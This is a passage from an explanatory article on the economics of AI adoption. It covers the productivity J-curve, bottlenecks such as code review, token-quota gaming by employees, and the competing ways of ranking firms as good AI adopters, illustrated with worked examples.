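Labour productivity appears to have risen by about 40% at plants that didn't use AI when other plants in the same firm did. This estimate relies on a similar instrumental variable, so it needs the same caution. If even part of the gain is real, the loss at an adopting plant overstates the loss to the whole firm.

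The later gains are much smaller than the term "J-curve" suggests. After a productivity loss of about 1.9%, firms one standard deviation higher on the AI index had 0.3% more growth in sales per worker over four years. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they imply that these firms had recovered less than a fifth of the loss by 2021. The study shows a dip and the start of a recovery, but its data end too early to show productivity passing its old level.

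Younger firms did better, and the coefficients imply about 2% extra growth in sales per worker for the very youngest firms, 0.8% for a ten-year-old firm and 0.3% for a 25-year-old firm. All these figures exclude firms that closed before 2021. McElheran and colleagues warn that the growth estimates are less reliable than those for the early losses and are probably too high.

McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play". Chatbots come closer to being so than machine vision systems, because employees can start using them without changing a production line. Chatbots may therefore cause smaller early losses, but their eventual gains may be smaller too. Nearly nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity, which is more consistent with few firms having reorganised than with most being deep in the dip of the J-curve.

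### Computers and the organisation of work

If complementary investment matters, firms that reorganise should gain more from the same technology. In 2002 Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms gained more from computers when they had also changed how they organised work.

This makes the average gain from a technology hard to interpret. Suppose computers raise productivity by 1% in a firm that changes nothing else and by 6% in a firm that reorganises. If a quarter of the buyers reorganise, the average gain is:

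0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 1% = 2.25%

Neither kind of firm gains 2.25%. A firm that doubled its computer budget without reorganising might gain hardly anything, even though computers were very useful to other firms. The same could be true of AI, which might help explain why the finance chiefs who spent more on it in 2025 did not report significantly larger gains.

Good managers may be more likely both to reorganise their firms and to use computers profitably, so the 2002 result doesn't prove that reorganising caused the extra gain. Reorganising can also leave a firm worse off. In the factory study, the older plants seem to have lost some of their effective practices as they brought in AI.

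### An excuse for any result

Critics object that the J-curve can be used to excuse any failure. Supporters can count a rise in productivity after a firm adopts AI as evidence for the theory, and if productivity falls or stays flat, they can say it is too early to see the gains.

The insurer example shows why this is a serious problem. If its claims system had been useless, measured productivity in year 2 would still have been 90, the same as for the successful project. In year 3 it would have been 90 instead of 93, a difference that one bad storm season could hide. The difference would become clear only in years 4 and 5, when productivity under the useless system would reach 95 and then 100. Until then, the managers of either project could say that they were at the bottom of the curve.

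Some recent papers reason this way. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which proposes a way to score firms' potential to gain from AI, argues that the returns exist but are delayed, and that the delay can last 20–30 years for major technologies. That is too long for managers or investors to wait to find out whether a project has failed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the J-curve, arguing that firms have adopted the tools but not yet the discipline of writing precise specifications and checking the results.

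Economists also disagree about the national figures. In February 2026, Fortune quoted Torsten Slok as saying that there may be a J-curve for AI, then adding "Maybe not". Brynjolfsson argued that productivity gains were already visible, because revised figures had cut American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept expanding. But productivity can rise for reasons other than AI, and the Federal Reserve's economists thought most of the increase had other causes.

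### Naming the investments, the delay and the firms

The best reply to the critics is to predict, before the results come in, which investments firms will make, how long the gains will take, and which firms should see them.

The insurer could write down before it starts that it will spend 25 person-years on the claims system, and that recorded output will be below $10 million for two years but at least 5% above that level by year 5. It could also predict that branches using the new system will outperform branches that only get chatbot subscriptions. If the branches still perform the same after year 5, the project has failed by the insurer's own standard.

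Naming the complementary investments a firm has made rules out many excuses for a dip in productivity. A firm that has bought AI subscriptions but spent no time on training, data or new processes isn't building hidden assets, so a dip is just a loss and the firm has no reason to expect a later rise. Firms could record the time spent on this work in their ordinary timesheets, which would also turn much of the hidden investment into a visible cost.

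The J-curve can also fail such tests, as it did for R&D and for the slowdown after 2004. McElheran and colleagues predicted that AI would hurt firms competing on low costs more than others, and found no statistically significant difference. But they published their predictions together with the results, which is a weaker test than announcing them in advance. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* gives a timeline for individual firms, with costs concentrated in the first 12–18 months and value emerging over 24–42 months. Data can refute this claim, provided nobody extends the deadline to 20–30 years if value hasn't emerged by month 42.

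Yu and colleagues describe a J-curve in profit margins, but it relates margins to AI scores, not to the time since adoption, so it would not settle the matter. A better test would follow two groups of firms with similar AI spending, one of which also invests heavily in reorganising. The theory predicts that the group investing heavily in reorganising will do worse at first and better later. In the factory study, early adopters were growing faster within four years of 2017. On a similar timetable, firms that began to reorganise around language models in 2023 should be growing faster than similar firms by 2027.

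## When time saved does not become output

Supporters of the J-curve expect gains once training and reorganization have had time to work. A less hopeful explanation for the lack of gains so far is that much of the time AI saves doesn't increase or improve what the firm sells. At the insurer where claims wait a week for a manager's approval, writing letters faster wouldn't get customers their money any sooner, even after five more years.

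### Speeding up one step

Suppose a share s of someone's work consists of one activity, and AI makes that activity k times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

The gain from speeding up part of the work is limited by the share of time that part takes, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI doubles the speed of tasks that take 20% of working time, output rises by about 11% (1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 1.11). Even if AI did that 20% instantly, output would rise by only 25%, because the other 80% takes as long as before.

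DX (2026), a company that measures software developers' productivity, cites Microsoft research showing that engineers spend only about 14% of their time writing code. At that share, doubling coding speed would raise output by 7.5%, and instant coding would raise it by 16%. Developers report gains in this range. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* describes data in which they save about four hours a week and the productivity gain has stayed near 10%, while the share of production code written by AI with little human help rose from 22% to 26.9% in one quarter.

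The formula assumes that people can spend the time they save on the rest of the job. For example, an insurer might have ten people who finish 100 claims a day, with two drafting letters and eight assessing and approving claims. AI then doubles the drafters' speed. If the drafters can use the time they save to help with assessments, the team finishes about 111 claims a day, as the formula predicts. If they can't, the team still finishes 100, because the other eight work no faster than before.

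### Handing over several steps at once

Gains may also depend on the order of the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the result. Steps can also form a chain, in which AI passes each result straight to the next AI step and the worker checks only the final one.

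In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps. The worker repeats the request until the AI succeeds, so the expected time for a chain is:

time per attempt ÷ (chance of success at step 1 × chance at step 2 × …)

Suppose each attempt takes the data scientist 15 minutes to request and check, whether it covers one step or all three.

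| AI's success rate at each step | Three steps, each checked separately | One chain, checked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 70% | 64 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes | 21 minutes |

With an unreliable model, chaining wastes time because a failure at any step spoils the whole attempt. As the model improves, chaining eventually becomes the better choice, and the firm's gains then grow much faster.

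A firm may even benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist could build the analysis by hand in 10 minutes, while getting it from the AI as a separate step takes 17. But doing it by hand would split the chain, and the three steps would then take 43 minutes instead of 21.

AI could not chain the same three steps together if they were scattered among steps that need a person. Demirer, Horton and colleagues compare a lecturer, who can hand over a whole block of preparation, with a tutor, whose preparation is mixed in with questions and answers from the student. Two firms could therefore use AI for the same number of tasks and gain very different amounts.

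A test of the model combined official lists of the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's records of which tasks people use AI for. The steps that AI does tend to be next to each other. In occupations where the steps suited to AI are more scattered, workers use AI for a smaller share of their work. A given step is also more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI does the neighbouring steps. These results fit the model, but a language model supplied the order of the steps, and the data show where people use AI rather than how much they produce.

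The model also assumes that checking the final result catches every earlier mistake. A report based on the wrong sales figures can look fine, so real chains probably need more checking than the formula includes.

### From lines of code to releases

Software is the best place to look for productivity gains that do not become output, because developers' tools record almost every stage of their work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains only partly carried over into software output or employment.

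For agents, they trace the shortfall to code review, where colleagues check a change before it enters the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. So agents gave reviewers more work and initial code of lower quality, which is worse than speeding up one step without affecting the others.

The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams and says a preliminary version of the study found no significant increase in features shipped. The company suggests that coding was never the bottleneck at many firms. It adds that cautious firms have used AI mainly for low-risk work such as bug fixes, and that engineers may have spent the time they saved on more testing. If so, a count of features may leave out some of the gain.

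In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measure how much of the gain remains at each stage. They follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and match each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

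| What the study counts | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more review. To see what this implies, suppose a project has one review stage, and that code and review each account for half its costs. With this elasticity, output is:

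(0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Some of the decline in the table comes from the measures used. Jellyfish found that pull requests written with AI contain 18% more code on average, so lines of code exaggerate the increase in useful work. Releases may understate it, because a version with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Adopters had not been speeding up beforehand, but some may have started using agents because they were about to begin a big project.

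Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, though the increase varies by marketplace. Total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new ones were better.

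### Where the time goes

Some reported time savings may not be real. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a research review by Imas, describes an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In it, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. They used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's agents, so the slowdown is probably out of date. But their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how many hours AI saves them.

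Imas's review mentions that workers may also keep the saved time for themselves. It summarizes the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which 19% of workers at firms that provided chatbots and training said they saved more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2%, though recorded hours may not show whether workers left early. The earnings result doesn't prove that output stayed the same, because a firm can keep the gain as profit instead of raising pay.

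Engineers seem to have spent some of the time they saved on more of the same work. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified about 17 million task descriptions from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were the kind AI could help with, mostly routine coding. Adopting AI raised that share by one percentage point, so engineers did not move towards planning or strategy. These results cover coding assistants rather than agents.

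AI can also make a task much faster without saving any time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but METR's researcher believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

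One likely reason is that people give agents work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If nobody would have spent ten hours on it, the engineer has saved no time and has an hour less for other work. Whether the hour was well spent depends on what the dashboard is worth.

### Work that colleagues have to fix

Saving one person time can also create extra work for others. A consultant might use AI to write a 20-page memo in ten minutes, then send it to five colleagues who each spend half an hour finding out that it is wrong. The consultant's records would show high productivity, but the firm would have lost two and a half hours of the colleagues' time. People often call such material "workslop".

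*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed users of coding agents, and 55% of the 299 who answered the relevant question said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. This took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. That would offset up to 40% of the four hours a week that developers in ShiftMag's account say they save, although the two surveys covered different people. Some of the bad material may also have been ordinary human work.

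Users lost time on their own agents' mistakes too. Among 67 detailed answers about what had wasted their time, 49% described wrong or low-quality output, including plausible-looking fixes that turned out to be useless. Still, 51% of technical users said agents had reduced their mental load, compared with 31% who said agents had increased it, though colleagues bear part of the burden.

A firm that measures each person separately will miss the work that one person's output creates for others. If it pays programmers for the amount of code they produce, the fastest may look better partly because they leave more checking and maintenance to everyone else. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study, warns of this effect.

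### When token use becomes a target

Token counts are useful to a manager as long as nobody gains by raising them. A team that uses hardly any tokens may not have found a use for AI, or may not know how to start. At one organization in the interview study, AI-generated code was on course to rise from about four million lines a year to 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. A practitioner there did not know what the increase was worth. They compared code volume to a canary in a coal mine and thought managers shouldn't judge performance by it.

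Rewarding employees for using more tokens can make token counts a less reliable measure of useful AI use. Suppose one engineer uses 12 million tokens a month on useful work and another uses 4 million. Their manager then sets a quota of 10 million. The second engineer can meet it by asking an agent to rewrite old code and throwing away the result. Total use rises 38%, from 16 million to 22 million, although neither engineer has done any more useful work. Their counts are now 12 million and 10 million, even though the first engineer still uses three times as many tokens for useful work.

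This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Token counts are especially easy to inflate because the employer pays for the tokens and an agent can use millions without supervision. A ranking could be worse than a quota because someone in second place still has a reason to waste more tokens, while someone who has met a quota does not.

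Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after engineers made needless AI requests to look productive, according to Skila AI's post *Everyone Thinks AI Makes Coders Faster. 22,000 Devs Say Otherwise*. The post also reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months with no measurable gain in productivity, but it doesn't link that spending to a quota or ranking. It is a second-hand account on a site for developers, so it is weak evidence on both companies.

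Even if nobody gamed it, a ranking by tokens would reward the wrong thing. *Jellyfish AI Coding Productivity Study 2026*, a secondary account of data on 7,548 engineers, reports that the heaviest users completed twice as many pull requests with ten times as many tokens. That could still be worth the money. If their tokens cost $2,000 a month instead of $200, the extra $1,800 would be much less than a second engineer's salary. But an engineer who doubled their output with three times the tokens would rank well below them.

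Gaming also distorts comparisons between firms. A company with a leaderboard would look like a heavier adopter in usage records and spending data than a company whose staff do the same useful work without one.

Employers can reasonably reply that a quota gets people to experiment. An employee who tries a new tool loses an afternoon if it fails, while the firm gets most of the benefit if it works, so employees left to themselves may try too little. Useful experiments can also look like waste at first. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* asked about work that people had done only because an agent existed. Of the 44 who gave detailed answers, 36% described working in an unfamiliar codebase, language or area. One had fixed a bug in a system they knew nothing about. Much of this work led to better understanding before it led to finished code, if it ever did.

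Those answers don't show that a quota caused the experiments, and people often explore a useful tool without being told to. The argument also supports only a low and temporary quota, because the firm learns little from more token use once everyone has tried the tool. A manager who wants experiments could ask each person to try AI on three real tasks and write down what happened. Failures would then be worth reporting, and nobody would gain by leaving an agent running all night.

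### Firms that have bought access

Many firms are still working out what their AI spending has achieved. *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (The Star, August 2026) described a new field, "tokenomics", that tries to measure the return on this spending. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, November 2026) reported that most companies had given workers access to AI but hadn't figured out what to do next. At a private dinner for human resources executives, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value the spending had created.

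A missing explanation doesn't prove the money was wasted. Several of Peck's sources are also consultants, who benefit if companies believe they need help to reorganize. But their account fits the software studies, in which individuals work faster and the firm gains much less. They also describe a risk outside the workflow that faster work won't remove. Some banks have held back because they could be liable if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want.

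It is less clear whether firms can wait for better AI. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology divides software development into three stages, which are deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI shortens the building stage, but the newsletter argues that more capable models alone won't shorten the other two. Someone still has to find out what customers want and take responsibility for the result.

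Imas is more optimistic and expects better tools and reorganization to reveal the gains fairly soon. The GitHub study partly supports this view. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. Better AI has therefore increased output as well as the amount of code, although a 30% gain in releases is small compared with a 17-fold increase in lines of code.

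Improvements can also move the bottleneck instead of removing it. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* recounts a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, who helps lead the Claude Code team at Anthropic. Writing code and tests now rarely slows her team down, but verification, code review and security do. If a team with some of the best tools available still waits on checks, the next model probably won't end that wait at most other firms.

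Firms can act on bottlenecks now. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer recommends smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving people to later stages of software work, such as merging, releasing and maintaining code. At the insurer where claims wait a week for a manager's approval, letting a second person approve them could help customers more than doubling the number of AI tokens the insurer uses.

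## Candidate definitions of a good adopter

People who rank firms on AI adoption use at least seven definitions of a good adopter, and they often don't say which one they mean. In a ranking by AI spending, for example, an insurer doesn't move up by appointing a second person to approve claims, even if its customers get their money much sooner.

Three hypothetical firms show how much the definitions differ. At each firm, an employee produces $10,000 of value added per month before the firm pays for AI, and AI causes the gains.

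Firm A is a software company that built its product around AI and lets agents handle most releases from start to finish. It spends $2,000 per employee a month on AI and produces 4% more. Firm B is a law practice that tests each use of AI against its usual way of working and drops the ones that don't help. It spends $40 and produces 1% more. Firm C is an insurer that uses AI to settle simple claims. It spends $300 and produces 6% more.

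| What to compute | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending per employee per month | $2,000 | $40 | $300 | A |
| Output tokens per active user per month | 100 million | 1 million | 10 million | A |
| Share of cases that AI completes from start to finish | 60% | 0% | 25% | A |
| Does the firm describe itself as an AI company? | Yes | No | No | A |
| Value of the gain minus AI spending, per employee | −$1,600 | $60 | $300 | C |
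| Value of the gain divided by AI spending | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | B |
| Score for AI management practices, out of 10 | 4 | 8 | 7 | B |

Firm A leads on four of the seven, although it is the only one that loses money on AI.

### The highest spender

Ramp calls a firm "AI-pilled" if it is in the top 1% by AI spending per employee. The argument for this definition is that spending is better evidence of a firm's commitment to AI than a survey answer. A firm that pays $10,000 per employee a month for AI could have spent that money on wages, so somebody there presumably thinks the AI is worth it. Ramp also found that these firms buy from several AI suppliers, which suggests that they choose tools for particular jobs.

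Ranking firms by spending is a problem because spending is a cost. Firm A comes first because it pays $2,000 for something worth $400. A firm can also fall in the ranking just because it pays less for the same AI. Kharazian reported in November 2026 that the average price per million tokens had fallen 21% in a month.

The cut-off also depends on the sample. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the top 10% of firms planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee in 2026, or about $233 a month. Firm C would be in that group, but it spends less than half the $801 a month typical of the top 10% in Ramp's data.

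### The heaviest user

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user and calls the top 10% "frontier firms". It compares them with "typical firms", which fall between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In June 2026, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

Heavy use seems to go with more advanced use. At frontier firms, 21% of weekly users work with plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, the figures are 19% and 3%. OpenAI (2025) also reported that people save more time as they use more AI and apply it to more kinds of task.

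But dividing by active users can penalize a firm for spreading AI to more of its staff. Suppose a firm has 50 programmers who generate 100,000 tokens each, and it trains another 200 employees, who generate 10,000 each. Total use rises by 40%, but tokens per active user fall from 100,000 to 28,000. The firm could regain its old rank by removing the new users' accounts.

OpenAI picks a new top 10% every month, so the growing gap doesn't show that particular firms are pulling ahead, either. There will always be a top 10%, even if none of the firms in it gains anything. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens measure value imperfectly, but it has a commercial interest in customers using a lot of them.

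OpenAI has changed the measure twice. In 2025 it compared messages per seat, or paid user account. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* then compared tokens per worker, at the 95th percentile instead of in the top 10%. The gap on that version was 3.5-fold. Message volume explained only 36% of it, and the rest came from more tokens per message. A firm could have been at the frontier on one version and not on the next without changing how it used AI.

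Rankings of whole industries also depend on the measure. Finance and insurance ranks second of eight industries for adopting ChatGPT but last for how intensively its firms use it. OpenAI concludes that there is no single ranking.

### The firm that hands over whole workflows

Harvard Business School's AI Institute also writes about "frontier firms", but it means organizations that are "human led, agent operated". A firm could approximate this by measuring the share of all cases that AI completes without a person doing any of the steps. People would still set the rules and check a sample.

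This definition fits the evidence on bottlenecks well, because a process that AI runs from start to finish never waits for a person to do the next step.

Few firms seem to work this way yet. Stevens finds no sign in Ramp's token data of the "software factories" that many people in the technology industry describe. Customer service may be changing faster. Between June and October 2026, support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% to 13.3%. Kharazian thinks this may be due to chatbots.

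The result depends on where a workflow begins and ends. The American insurer Travelers has an AI assistant that takes customers through reporting a loss, answers questions about the policy and opens the claim in the company's systems. Travelers expects it to handle about 100,000 calls in its first year. On those calls, AI completes the whole workflow if it is defined as "report a loss", but only the first step if it is defined as "settle a claim".

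A more serious fault is that a badly handled case counts the same as a good one. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed about as difficult, even within one workflow. Today's models are much better, but a firm that uses AI for an entire workflow is still using it for the step it does worst.

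### The firm that reorganizes around AI

A firm may need to change its structure as well as its processes. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies startups built around AI. Its main sample came from Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises new companies. According to Antoine Buteau's summary, the paper counted 990 of the 2,891 startups as AI-native because they had tagged themselves as AI companies.

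For a larger group of venture-backed startups, the researchers trained software to classify companies as AI-native or not from their descriptions. Given an AI-native startup and one that isn't, the software scores the AI-native one higher about 81% of the time.

AI-native startups were 25% smaller than others of the same age and industry. Managers and entry-level workers each made up a share of staff about 15% lower, and the hierarchy was half a level flatter. Investors valued the two kinds of company about equally, so the AI-native ones were worth more per employee. In the larger group, the difference per employee was 76%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

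Giving staff AI tools doesn't seem to explain the smaller teams. AI-native startups mentioned tools such as GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often in their job advertisements, but this did not predict a smaller headcount. Building AI into the product predicted a headcount smaller by about ten people. One of the paper's examples is Gamma, whose customers use AI to make their own presentations. It serves millions of users with about 30 employees, whereas a design agency needs a person to work on each order.

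The definition is hard to apply to most firms, because an established bank, for example, can't become a startup. A startup can also call itself an AI company because investors like the label. Valuations reflect what investors expect rather than what a company produces. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the advantage in value per employee could disappear without any change at the companies.

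*Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, provides better evidence that reorganizing helps firms. One group received information about how other firms had reorganized production around AI. Compared with the control group, these startups found 44% more uses for AI, earned 1.9 times as much revenue, and wanted 39.5% less outside capital and no more workers. The startups were all young, though, and in the factory study older plants suffered most when they brought in AI.

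### The largest gain net of cost

Most owners would probably say that a good adopter is a firm that makes the most from AI after paying for it:

net gain per employee = percentage gain × value added per employee − AI cost per employee

At firm C this is 6% of $10,000, minus $300, or $300 a month. Firm B makes $60 and firm A loses $1,600.

Peck reports that boards are pressing chief executives to get value from their AI spending. One recruiter told her that some companies are replacing 20–30% of their senior leaders because those leaders can't make the change to AI.

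The advantage of this definition is that both waste and missed opportunities count against a firm. Its main fault is that the firm has to estimate the gain, because it can't see what it would have produced without AI.

Net gain also has to include all the costs. If training and checking take up another $250 of staff time per employee at firm C, its net gain falls to $50, below firm B's. A firm that counts only its AI bill tends to overstate its net gain.

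Vereckey writes in *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship* that some startups now judge themselves by a simpler figure, annual recurring revenue per full-time employee. This is roughly the yearly value of their subscriptions divided by their full-time staff, and it leaves out the cost of AI. If revenue rose in line with value added, firm A would appear on this measure to have gained four times as much as firm B.

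### The highest return per dollar

Return per dollar is the value of the gain divided by the cost of the AI. Firm B gets $2.50 back for each dollar, firm C gets $2.00 and firm A gets 20 cents. Finance departments often compare projects this way. This makes sense when money is short, because a firm that can afford only some of its projects should usually start with those that return the most per dollar.

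Ranking firms by this definition favours those that do very little. If firm B copied firm C's system and got the same results, it would spend another $260 per employee and gain another $500. Its return would fall from 2.5 to 2.0, so it would count as a worse adopter. But its net gain would rise from $60 to $300 per employee, and most owners would prefer that.

### The best management practices

The last definition is based on how a firm runs its AI, regardless of what the firm spends or gains. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) develops a questionnaire that asks whether leaders run structured experiments with AI, turn what people learn into everyday practice, and let staff disagree about AI. Its 202 respondents gave an average score of 6.04 for being able to ask for help with AI and 4.20 for structured experiments. A firm's overall score could be the average of its employees' answers.

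When a firm scores low on a particular practice, its managers have something they can change straight away. From a net loss of $1,600, firm A can tell that something is wrong, but not what to do about it.

Choosing which practices to count is difficult. OpenAI recommends measuring how deeply staff use AI, setting rules for what agents may do, investing in training, and spreading whatever works. These all sound sensible, but the list comes from looking at heavy users. If light users also run training sessions, the sessions don't explain the difference in use. And if heavy use isn't the same as good use, copying the heaviest users could make a firm worse off.

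### Why the best amount is not the largest

A firm normally puts AI to its most valuable uses first, so each extra dollar tends to bring in less than the one before. One simple curve with this property is:

monthly gain per employee = √(K × monthly AI spending per employee)

K measures, in dollars, how much valuable work the firm has for AI. For firm C, K is $1,200, because √(1,200 × 300) = 600. The table shows what would happen if firm C changed its budget.

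| AI spending | Gain | Net gain | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $219 | $179 | 5.5 |
| $100 | $346 | $246 | 3.5 |
| $300 | $600 | $300 | 2.0 |
| $600 | $849 | $249 | 1.4 |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 | 1.0 |
| $2,000 | $1,549 | −$451 | 0.8 |

Net gain is highest when the firm spends $300 on AI. Below that amount, another dollar of spending brings in more than a dollar, and above it, another dollar brings in less. A firm that maximized the gain before costs would spend too much, because that gain keeps rising with spending. Maximizing the return per dollar would lead it to spend too little, since that return is highest for the smallest budget.

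The best budget also depends on the business. If the same kind of curve applies to the other two firms, their figures imply a K of 80 for firm A and 250 for firm B. With this curve, the best budget is a quarter of K.

| | Actual spending | Best spending | Actual net gain | Best possible net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $20 | −$1,600 | $20 |
| B | $40 | $62.50 | $60 | $62.50 |
| C | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

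Firm B now looks much better, because it gets 96% of the net gain available to it. It trails firm C mainly because a law practice, in this example, has less work that AI can do well. One could therefore define a good adopter as a firm that comes close to its own best possible net gain. That seems fairer to managers than comparing net gains across industries, but it requires knowing the whole curve, and a firm can observe only its current point on it.

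Real curves can also have a different shape. An insurer may gain nothing from a claims system until it has cleaned up its records, so a small budget would lose money, leaving a choice between a large budget and none. The curve moves as prices change. In this example, halving the price of AI would double K and raise firm C's best budget from $300 to $600.

Actual use fits the idea that industries differ. In OpenAI's data, frontier firms in information and technology generate 11.7 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in the same industry, compared with 5.3 times in manufacturing. Typical firms use similar amounts across industries. Perhaps software companies have more work that suits agents. But the data measure how much firms use AI, not how much would be best for them, and some of the heaviest users may be well past their optimum.

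A ranking that pools all industries will therefore tend to pick out software companies. Comparing each firm with others in its own industry would help, but firms in the same industry can still be very different. Finance, for example, includes both investment banks and village insurance brokers.

### Practices or results

Net gain and return per dollar define good adoption by results, while practice scores and measures of workflows and reorganization define it by what the firm does. Spending and token use measure only how much AI a firm buys or uses, so they fit neither group. Defining good adoption by results is appealing because even excellent AI management has little point if it never improves anything.

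However, results depend partly on luck. Suppose AI raises output by exactly 2% at each of 1,000 firms, while everything else moves each firm's annual output up or down with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Someone who credited AI with the whole change would conclude that it had raised output at the top 100 firms by almost 11% on average. If luck is independent from year to year, the same 100 firms would average a 2% gain the following year.

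The three invented firms avoid this problem only because AI causes all their gains. But even gains caused by AI depend partly on luck. Two drug companies could use the same model in the same way to search for new compounds, and only one might find a drug. In the startup experiment, the revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. A ranking by revenue would therefore tend to pick out a minority of the firms that received the information, even if others had used it just as well.

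Judging adopters by their results also favours firms that were already strong. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes that the American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had more assets, more employees and higher investment in research than those that didn't. An insurer with mediocre managers but 20 years of tidy claims records could gain 6% from AI, while a better-run rival with paper files gained 3%.

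Which firms count as good adopters also depends on when they are measured. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found early losses in factories that adopted AI, and a ranking made during that period could have labelled some factories that later did well as poor adopters.

A practice score avoids much of this, but it can go out of date. Suppose a firm in 2023 listed the tasks its consultants should never give to AI, based on the mistakes models made then. That was good practice at the time, but following the same list today would probably mean doing a lot of work by hand needlessly. Evidence on how to organize a firm also ages. Kim and Koning used workforce data from January 2025, and Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) points out that their results predate the latest tools.

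Some practices should stay useful longer than others. Using an agent for code review may be a bad idea one year and a good one the next. Testing each new model on a sample of last month's cases, and comparing the results with what staff did, should remain sensible for as long as models keep changing. Firm B already does something similar, so it would notice if AI became more useful to lawyers.

Firms can also fake practices more easily than results. For example, a company can hold weekly training sessions and learn nothing. Practices still seem the better guide for judging one firm in one year, because a single year's results depend so much on luck. But this is true only of practices that lead to better results across many firms. Researchers can check whether they do, as they have for management practices in general.

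### Good for whom

None of these definitions specify who benefits. Firm C's AI is worth $600 per employee a month and costs $300. The $300 net gain could go to the owners as profit, to the staff as higher pay, or to customers as lower premiums.

The firm could use its 6% gain to handle 6% more claims with the same staff, or the same number of claims with about 5.7% fewer people. Output per employee is the same either way, but the people who lose their jobs are unlikely to consider the second option good adoption. At Block, the company behind the payment service Square, the workforce fell from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. HCAMag reports that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools and said a much smaller team could do more and do it better. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of those jobs would have been lost without AI.

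AI-native startups may look excellent to their investors but much less appealing to new graduates. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* (2026) reports that their hires are especially likely to be men, have degrees from elite universities and live in Silicon Valley. Kim and Koning worry that uneven adoption could widen gaps between workers and between founders.

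The Ramp study found more entry-level employees at firms that spent heavily on AI, so the evidence on junior staff isn't all negative. Small teams at startups don't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall, because more people may start companies if doing so becomes cheaper.

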